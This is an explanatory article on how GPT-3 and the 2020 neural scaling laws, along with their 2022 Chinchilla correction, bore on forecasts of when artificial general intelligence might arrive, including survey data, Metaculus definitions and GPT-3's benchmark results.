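# GPT-3, the scaling hypothesis and the first shortening of AGI timelines, 2020–2021

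## What forecasters believed before 2020, and how a shift is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do. Researchers have guessed at its arrival date since the 1950s, and by the 2010s their guesses spanned about a century. In January 2020 the American company OpenAI published formulas linking the accuracy of language models, which are programs that predict text, to their size and training. In May it presented GPT-3, a very large language model. Some forecasters then moved their AGI dates earlier, and others did not. To judge these changes, readers need to know how the models work, what event each forecaster was dating, and what forecasters believed before OpenAI published this work.

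### How a language model works

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability. To produce text, the program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

A neural network computes the probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions that involve millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. The parameters start as random values. In training, the computer runs through a large body of text, compares the network's prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of that token.

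The loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss for a text is the mean over its tokens. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 1 bit, and one that always gave it one eighth would have a loss of 3 bits. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. A lower loss means better predictions, but no model reaches zero on real text, because the writer could often have chosen a different word.

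Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Because the totals are so large, researchers often measure it in petaflop/s-days instead. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, from AI Impacts, defines a petaflop/s-day as 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

### Timelines, and what they put a date on

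In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year AGI arrives. Its median is the year by which the forecaster gives arrival a 50% chance. Metaculus, for example, is a website that collects forecasts from the public and combines them. In July 2025 its combined forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027, with a quarter of the probability before 28 December 2025 and a quarter after 9 May 2030. The distribution was skewed towards late dates, with the upper quartile three years from the median, the lower quartile sixteen months from it, and 1.5% of the probability after 2200.

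An individual forecaster's range can be far wider. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence in 2016 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a 70% interval of roughly 10 to 120 years for his own timeline and called even that unstable. With a range that wide, a five-year shift in the median is a small change of opinion.

Forecasters have also defined the event itself in several ways. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for something easier, a machine that matches an ordinary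 person in most professions. Muehlhauser listed some of the details such a definition leaves open, including whether it requires 95% of occupations or 70%, allows six months of training or twelve, and permits a cost equal to a human's wage or 10,000 times as high. He found that forecasters rarely specified any of this.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. As LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out, this defines the system by its effects on the world, whereas AGI is defined by its capabilities. A machine that only did scientific research might qualify as transformative without being able to do most human jobs. The definition is loose enough to cause confusion. *The Transformative Potential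 of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found it far from obvious what "comparable" would mean in practice, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, conceded that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

"Weakly general AI" is Metaculus's term, and it comes down to four tests. The site first put the question under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and renamed it later. A single unified system has to:

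- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which only the meaning reveals what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
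- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A "unified" system must be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so a bundle of separate programs does not count.

Metaculus also runs a question on "general AI", separate from the "weakly general AI" question that Anthony (2020) set. Its tests, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, include a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, and general robotic capabilities. At the end of October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. A reader who saw the 2033 date one week and the 2027 date the next could conclude that forecasters expected AGI more than five years sooner, even if none of them had changed a prediction.

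### Opinion at the end of 2019

The dates researchers gave before 2020 clustered around the middle of the century. Of the surveys available to him, Muehlhauser thought only Müller and Bostrom's poll of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists had chosen its experts properly. The median date its respondents gave for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2050. The mean was 2072 because a few gave very late dates.

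Most researchers seem to have thought the obstacle was missing ideas. The AI scientists Muehlhauser had talked to mostly expected software, not hardware, to be the bottleneck. As an example, he said that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in raw power for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that could survive outdoors on its own. People who reasoned this way would list what current systems lacked (hierarchical planning, long-term memory, some way to combine logic with statistical learning) and guess how long each would take. Muehlhauser used such a list to predict confidently that HLMI would not arrive within ten years.

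The evidence that this was the majority view is informal, but the reports from both sides agree. Muehlhauser was reporting conversations that were three years old by 2019. The other testimony comes from people who disagreed with the majority. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay arguing that simple networks become intelligent when made large enough, describes that idea as very unpopular among researchers.

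A minority expected progress in AI to depend mainly on computing power. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had held a version of this view since the 1970s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, nervous tissue whose function engineers had partly copied. The retina makes about 10 million detections of edges and motion per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS. Moravec extrapolated the fall in computing prices and concluded that a machine this powerful would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He argued that the price had to be low because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do.

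Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check was loose because Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction. His estimates had also changed before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalled a figure from the 1970s of a trillion operations per second, a hundredth of the later one. He expected the hardware in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2050 for machines that would begin to rival human intelligence. Muehlhauser put very little weight on extrapolations of this kind, because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and every allowance he had seen for the difficulty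 of software looked like a guess.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) was the best-known statement of the minority view in 2019, but it gave no dates. Rich Sutton, a leading figure in machine learning by trial and error, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation eventually win. In the pattern he described, researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, the program improves for a while and then stalls, and a cruder method with far more computation overtakes it. In chess and Go, search (later joined by learning from self-play) beat programs full of human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and phonemes, and computer vision followed the same pattern. Sutton thought the field had still not absorbed the lesson. He wanted researchers to look for methods that can discover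 things for themselves, and he left open whether anyone had found the right ones. He did not claim that existing methods only need to be scaled up, though the essay is sometimes read that way.

*AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000 times. The two-year doubling associated with Moore's law would have produced a sevenfold rise. The series began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. OpenAI multiplied the cards' rated speed by the training time and an assumed utilisation of one third to get about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep. According to OpenAI, the growth came mainly from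 researchers using more chips at once and paying for them, and less from better chips.

The trend therefore depended on growing budgets, which could not continue indefinitely. OpenAI thought the growth might last several more years, since the biggest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that experiments growing at this pace would soon become unaffordable. Ben Garfinkel drew a pessimistic conclusion from the coming end of the trend. In reply, the essay *On AI and Compute* raised the possibility that compute would pass the level of the brain before the money ran out. Carey had suggested as a milestone the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years, enough in principle to reach an adult's level of intelligence if the algorithms learned as well as a brain does. The majority's objection applies to that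 condition. The trend had already broken by the time of GPT-3, which took only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system. Two years of growth at the old rate would have multiplied the figure by more than a hundred.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was the first language model that the minority could cite as concrete evidence. It had 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as its predecessor GPT, and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree without being trained for these tasks. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human level above 92%. It wrote passages that stayed coherent for a page or more, but it also repeated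 itself, changed the subject without reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics, only about half its samples were reasonable. It remained well behind specialised systems in translation and summarising.

OpenAI hypothesised that these abilities would improve with more compute and data. It held back the full GPT-2 model at first, citing concerns about misuse such as fake news and spam, and released larger versions in stages. GPT-2 had shown that a model could pick up a range of tasks as a by-product of predicting text, but not how far this would go. Many observers expected the next increase in size to bring diminishing returns. *The Scaling Hypothesis* recounts that its writer had been one of them. After looking at the larger models that followed GPT-2, the writer had suspected that by 100 billion parameters further growth would be hard to justify.

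### How a group's median moves

A group's median forecast can move from 2060 to 2040 without its members changing their minds. The best evidence that they did change their minds is a pair of dated forecasts from the same people using the same definition. Even then, it can be hard to establish why they did. Muehlhauser noticed that when he talked someone out of one part of their reasoning, their overall date rarely moved, which suggests that the date did not depend on the reasons they gave. Forecasts can also drift for no reason. A person who says "twenty years away" every year moves the predicted date a year later each time, and Muehlhauser's impression from a chart of past predictions was that the median had done roughly this.

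The median can also move because different people answer. Suppose five forecasters give 2035, 2045, 2060, 2070 and 2090, so the median is 2060. A year later, the two with the latest dates drop out and two newcomers give 2030 and 2040. The answers are now 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2060, and the median has fallen to 2040 though nobody has changed a forecast. Real groups differ by enough for this to matter. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. The risk is greatest on an open site like Metaculus, where people come and go freely and an impressive new system may well attract the people it impresses most.

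Forecasts can also differ because the question changes. When Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents about the full automation of labour instead of HLMI, a logically similar event, the 50% date was 122 years away instead of 45. Respondents also gave earlier dates when asked for the year that goes with a given probability than when asked for the probability that goes with a given year. Such differences add up across surveys. Müller and Bostrom's experts gave 2050 for HLMI, while the 45 years in the later survey, counted from 2016, gives 2061. The later survey asked a different set of researchers about a much more demanding kind of machine and combined their answers by another method, so the later date need not mean that the field lost confidence in the few years between the surveys.

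## January 2020: the scaling laws for language models

GPT-2 left open whether performance would keep improving with larger models trained the same way. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI partly answered this question in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that short formulas described the loss of nearly all of them. With these formulas, researchers could estimate a model's loss before training it. The paper's advice on how to spend a training budget was wrong, but researchers only discovered this two years later. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that their formulas contradicted each other at large scale.

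### What the experiments measured

The models were mostly Transformers, the 2017 neural network design that GPT-2 also used. Their training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, and it contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. The amount of training text ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. A standard run made 250,000 updates to the parameters, each based on about half a million tokens, so the model went through the full collection five to six times. Kaplan and colleagues then measured the loss on text they had held back from training.

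"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated training compute at about six operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, and working out how to change the parameter takes about four more operations. By this estimate, a standard training run of the largest model took about 14 petaflop/s-days.

The shape of the network made little difference. With the parameter count fixed, Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and move the loss by only a few percent. Their count left out the parameters that encode vocabulary and token position, because the trend was much cleaner without them. The type of network did matter. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones.

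### Three power laws

A language model's size, the amount of text it is trained on and the compute used to train it can each limit its performance. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each factor, which applies when the other two are not limiting performance.

| What limits the model | Fitted loss, in nats per token | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 84% of the former loss |
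| Tokens of training text (D) | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 80% |
| Compute (C), in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 89% |

These are power laws, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. They form straight lines on a chart with logarithmic axes. The large constants depend on how the software cuts text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more because they determine how fast the loss falls. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, so halving the loss requires about a million times the compute.

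The returns to scale were poor but very regular. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude and the parameter law over six, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from either trend at the upper end. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without reference to individual molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law, but nobody had a theory that explained these exponents. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that without such a theory, it was hard to know when to trust the scaling laws.

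*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) had already reported similar power laws, based on work at the Chinese company Baidu that used about 50 years' worth of processor time. The researchers trained models on larger and larger portions of a data set, finding the best model for each size, in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponent was about 0.066 for models that predict words and 0.094 for models that predict single characters, far below the 0.5 or 1 that most theory suggested. Better network designs reduced the error at every data size but did not change the exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded from the small exponents that language models would need much more data to become much more accurate. Kaplan and colleagues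 found exponents of about the same size but drew the more hopeful conclusion that larger models would continue to do better.

### Very large models, comparatively little text

Given a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the large model, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." In their fit, the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times as large and train it on less than twice as much text.

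The advice looks odd next to the table, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes, since the exponent for data is higher than the one for parameters. The explanation lies in another of the paper's formulas, which gives the loss partway through training:

loss = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of parameter updates, adjusted for how much text goes into each. Ten times as many updates reduce the second term by 83%, while ten times as many parameters reduce the first by only 16%. After a fairly short run the second term is nearly gone, so lowering the loss much further requires starting with a larger model. Large models also needed fewer tokens than small ones to reach the same loss.

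It followed that developers should stop training when the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that developers usually continued until it was only 2% above. They calculated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped at the 10% point, could reach the same loss with about an eighth of the updates and 65% less compute.

OpenAI followed the advice with GPT-3. According to the paper that presented it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The series also included seven smaller models, and OpenAI trained all eight on the same amount of text.

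### Extending the line a thousandfold

The GPT-3 models continued the compute trend for two more orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure from the power law. Their results gave a new fit. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, write it in a form equivalent to

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop/s-days. The rule of six operations per parameter per token puts GPT-3 at about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, and the usual figure is 3,640. The power of compute at that point is 3,640^(−0.048), or 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of about 1.73 nats. For a model with a thousand times the compute, 3.64 million petaflop/s-days, the formula gives about 1.24.

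A loss of 1.73 nats means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 18%, taking the geometric mean over the text. At 1.24 nats, the probability is about 29%. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore reduces the loss by 28% and makes this average probability 1.6 times as high.

A scaling law predicts only a model's loss. It does not predict whether a model with a loss of 1.24, for example, could answer questions, write programs or do a job. Kaplan and colleagues listed as an open question whether further falls in loss would make models better at useful tasks. They thought a smooth curve might conceal sudden changes in ability.

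The formula doesn't include dates either. A thousandfold increase in compute is ten doublings, which would take just under three years at the pace OpenAI had measured for the largest training runs after 2012, and twenty years at the pace of Moore's law. To predict a year for AGI from the scaling law, a forecaster also had to estimate how quickly spending on compute would grow and what loss would be low enough for AGI.

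### Where the laws contradict each other

Another problem with the figure of 1.24 is that the laws cannot all hold that far out. The loss on real text cannot approach zero as a pure power law does, so the lines would have to level off at some point. Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas would also fail for another reason, possibly sooner.

If a developer follows the paper's advice and uses each piece of text once, the amount of text, D, grows only as about C^0.26, where C is compute. Under the data law, the lowest loss achievable with that text falls as D^(−0.095), or roughly C^(−0.025). Under the compute law, the loss falls as C^(−0.05), about twice as fast. On a log-log plot, the two laws are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Past the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of them must be wrong by then.

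Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing near 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, at a loss of about 1.7 nats. Small changes in the exponents moved it substantially, so they allowed for a tenfold error in either direction. They described the point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 was within that margin in both compute and parameters, and the loss still deviated only slightly from the trend.

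Putting GPT-3's own numbers into the data law makes this less surprising. For 300 billion tokens, the law gives a minimum loss of about 1.64, a little below the compute fit's 1.73, so the two were still compatible. At a thousand times the compute, they no longer are, because the advice would then call for roughly 2 trillion tokens, for which the data law gives a minimum of about 1.4, well above the compute fit's 1.24. These comparisons are rough, since the data law came from smaller models and a somewhat different collection of text, but they show that the thousandfold extrapolation extends the compute line past the point where "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted it would break down.

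Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the compute and data lines might cross at the point where a model had extracted all the reliable information in the text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the unpredictability of language itself. Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in image models and proposed a less dramatic explanation, that larger models learn more efficiently from each example until they learn nearly all they can from a single pass through the data. The compute line would then bend to follow the data line, and developers would have to change the balance between model size and data. They did not claim to know which explanation was right.

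### Images, video and mathematics

One possible explanation for the power laws was some peculiarity of human language. In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues tested this by training Transformers on small images, on video, on images paired with captions and on mathematical problems that a computer had generated. They changed little between one kind of data and the next. The loss followed a regular curve each time, though outside language the formula needed an extra constant:

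loss = L∞ + (x0 / x)^α

where x is the model size or compute. The constant L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Henighan and colleagues interpreted it as the randomness of the data itself, and the rest of the loss as what the model had still to learn. On images of 8 by 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters had almost nothing left to learn. For language they found no sign of a floor, even with the results of the largest GPT-3 models.

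The part of the loss above the floor fell with compute at an exponent of 0.19 for 8-by-8-pixel images, 0.10 for 32-by-32-pixel images, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics. These exponents are not directly comparable with the much smaller 0.048 for language, because the language fit covers the whole loss. Subtracting a floor would make the language line steeper, but nobody knew where that floor was.

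In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than any in their training data. But when Henighan and colleagues compared models of different sizes with the same training loss, the models performed about equally on these problems. Larger models did better only because they reached a lower training loss.

For someone inclined to expect a lot from scale, this was good evidence that the power laws reflected something general about how these networks learn. The paper also found that the best model size grew with compute, C, as roughly C^0.7 for every kind of data, close to the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended for text. This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because several people had worked on both papers.

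### The correction of 2022

For two years most developers of large models followed the advice to favour size. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion, but both trained on about as much text as GPT-3. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then repeated the analysis in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance between parameters and text by three methods, and each time found that both should grow at about the same rate, close to C^0.5, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make both about three times as large.

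Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run, and the final loss is best when the learning rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, planned for about 130 billion tokens, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than the same models would have reached in runs planned to stop there. They had tried different schedules and found that these made little difference to models trained until they stopped improving, but they advised stopping well before that. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend curves slightly, which makes projections from small models to large ones misleading.

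To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public text collection, and did better on most tests of ability. Some of the gain on the Pile may be spurious, because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages. In a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion, they trained two models using 10^21 operations each. One had 4.7 billion parameters, about the size recommended in 2020, and the other had 2.8 billion. The smaller model had the lower loss.

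Their own formula shows where GPT-3 had gone wrong:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The two exponents are close together, whereas in the 2020 formula the exponent for training length was ten times the exponent for size. With GPT-3's figures, the term for limited size comes to about 0.06 and the term for limited text to about 0.25, so most of the loss that more resources could have removed was due to a shortage of text. Two of the three methods gave around 4 trillion tokens as the right amount for a model of GPT-3's size, more than ten times what it had, and the third gave 12 trillion. The floor of 1.69 nats is close to the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues had guessed, but this may well be a coincidence, because the two papers used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

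Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large models to compare, Gopher and Chinchilla. The curve in their data led them to think the best models might be even smaller.

The correction changed the exponents and the advice but kept the power law, now with a floor on the loss for language as well. This form is still the standard description. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, uses it and says that the loss above the floor often follows a power law over large but finite ranges. Because the slope can differ between experimental settings, it treats a scaling law as a "local empirical model" instead of a universal theorem. That is a reason to distrust long extrapolations, but it is not a new measurement of whether the largest models of 2026 still follow the power law.

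The correction affected forecasts in two opposite ways. It meant that developers could have reached a lower loss in 2020 for the money they were already spending, which favours earlier dates. But it also meant that larger models needed more compute than previously thought. A model with ten times the parameters called for about 23 times the compute under the 2020 rule and about 100 times under the 2022 rule. Anyone who had used the 2020 rule to date AGI by when a network of a given size would become affordable had therefore set the date too early by that reckoning.

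## May to July 2020: what GPT-3 did and how it was received

At the end of May 2020, OpenAI published evidence about which tasks a much larger language model could do, a question the scaling laws had left open. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues tried GPT-3 on dozens of tests. On some it beat systems trained specifically for the task, but on others it did no better than guessing. The paper drew little notice at first, and GPT-3 became famous only in July, when people with access began posting what they had made with it.

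### The model and its cost

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's. About 60% of its training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from books, English Wikipedia and a better selection of web pages. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia about three times but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

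Brown and colleagues did not say how much the 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training cost, but it can be roughly estimated. If each Nvidia V100 chip managed 30 trillion useful operations per second, about a quarter of its rated maximum, the run took 2.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $1 to $2 per chip-hour, the run cost between $3 million and $6 million, excluding salaries and failed runs. OpenAI had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in. Brown and colleagues judged it too expensive to retrain the model, so they compared scores with and without the affected questions and in most cases found little difference.

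### Few-shot learning

In 2020 developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it. They trained it further on thousands of solved examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands, which changed its parameters. Few-shot learning leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts some solved examples into the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples. Brown and colleagues also tested it with a single example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot).

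In LAMBADA, one of their tests, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. Ordinary language models do badly at this, partly because nothing in the passage indicates that only one word is missing, so they assign some probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises. A solved example in their prompt reads "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". The unsolved one at the end reads "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a ____. →". Because a single word follows the arrow in each solved example, the model is likely to give a single word here too.

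With 15 such examples, GPT-3 got 86.4% of the passages right. In the ordinary format with no examples it got 76.2%, and the previous record was 68.0%. With one example it got only 72.5%, perhaps because one is too few to show the pattern. The examples lowered the score of the smallest of the eight models by about 20 percentage points. On most tasks, larger models benefited more from examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, describes the ability to use examples as mostly absent in GPT-2.

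Brown and colleagues could not tell how far GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt and how far it recognised one from its training, so "learning" may be the wrong word for some of this. They thought the balance varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, because a few pairs of sentences are not enough to teach French. Word puzzles are a better candidate for learning from the prompt. When the researchers put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original, GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred.

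### Where GPT-3 did well

Arithmetic attracted attention because nobody had trained the model to do it. Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted only exact answers. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored as follows:

| Problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
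| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |

The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only half the time and every other kind less than 10% of the time. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected the largest one to do much worse than it did. To see whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They searched for only two ways of writing each problem, so they could have missed problems written differently. But GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating the answers rather than recalling them.

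GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA without looking anything up, its best result on factual questions. The best earlier system, which was fine-tuned and could search 21 million documents, scored 68.0%. On Natural Questions, which depends more on fine details from Wikipedia, GPT-3 scored 29.9% and the earlier system scored 44.5%. On analogy questions formerly used in the SAT, the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2%, above the college applicants' average of 57%.

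Readers could hardly tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. The researchers gave the model three real articles and the headline of a fourth, and it wrote about 200 words to match. About 80 Americans then judged a mixture of real and generated articles and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Other groups were right 76% of the time about the smallest model's articles and 86% about those of a deliberately bad model. With articles of about 500 words, readers were again right 52% of the time. A program picked the generated articles, so nobody hand-picked the best ones. The researchers told readers not to look anything up, so the experiment measured whether the text read like news, not whether it was true.

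GPT-3 also did well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, one of the four tests for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus. It scored 88.6%, up from GPT-2's 70.7%, but this result is less certain because 132 of the 273 test items had appeared in its training text. The Metaculus question requires 90% on a robust version of the test. On Winogrande, a harder set of similar problems, GPT-3 scored 77.7%, while people score 94%.

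### Where it did no better than guessing

GPT-3 failed at one test that involved judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reproduces an example in which one sentence mentions an outfitter who equips a safari, the other mentions an outfitter who sells boots, and the expected answer is no. GPT-3 got 49.4% of these questions right, while random guessing would get 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings of the prompt, and none worked well.

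GPT-3 also did poorly on Adversarial NLI, in which the model has to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. It scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the test's three rounds, where guessing gives 33%. All the smaller models stayed at about chance, even on the third round. On reading comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese high schools, GPT-3 scored 46.8%, against a record of 90.0%. When given words spelled backwards, it restored only 0.4% of them. This task is harder for the model because it receives text in word-sized pieces rather than letters.

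SuperGLUE, which researchers often used to rank models, averages results on eight language tasks. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples.

Brown and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in the model. Its longer texts repeated themselves, lost coherence and contradicted earlier passages. It had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. It was trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, and it was expensive to run. It had also picked up prejudices from its training text. For 83% of the 388 occupations tested, it was more likely to continue with a word for a man than with one for a woman. They thought its failures at comparing two sentences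 might come from its design, since GPT-3 processes text strictly from left to right and cannot reprocess the first sentence in light of the second.

One limitation in the list bears directly on AGI. Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", referring to the kind of training GPT-3 had received. Such training treats every token as equally important, teaches a model to predict rather than to act towards a goal, and gives it no experience of the physical world. They suggested adding images, human feedback on what to aim for, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. They concluded that very large language models might be an important ingredient of general language systems. People who argued in 2020 that scale alone would be enough went further than the researchers who built GPT-3.

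### May and June: a disappointing paper?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who had used GPT-2 extensively and ran a bot based on it, published the best-known early criticism, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The post was for readers who already took language models seriously. nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what size could do when few people knew. By 2020 several groups had built larger models on the same plan, and GPT-3 was the next of these. Despite its size, it scored well below the record on SuperGLUE.

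A commenter replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted more general abilities from larger models, and that GPT-3 had now confirmed the prediction. A successful test at a hundred times the size is good evidence that the trend continues. For a forecaster, that is more important than whether the method is new, which matters to someone choosing what to research.

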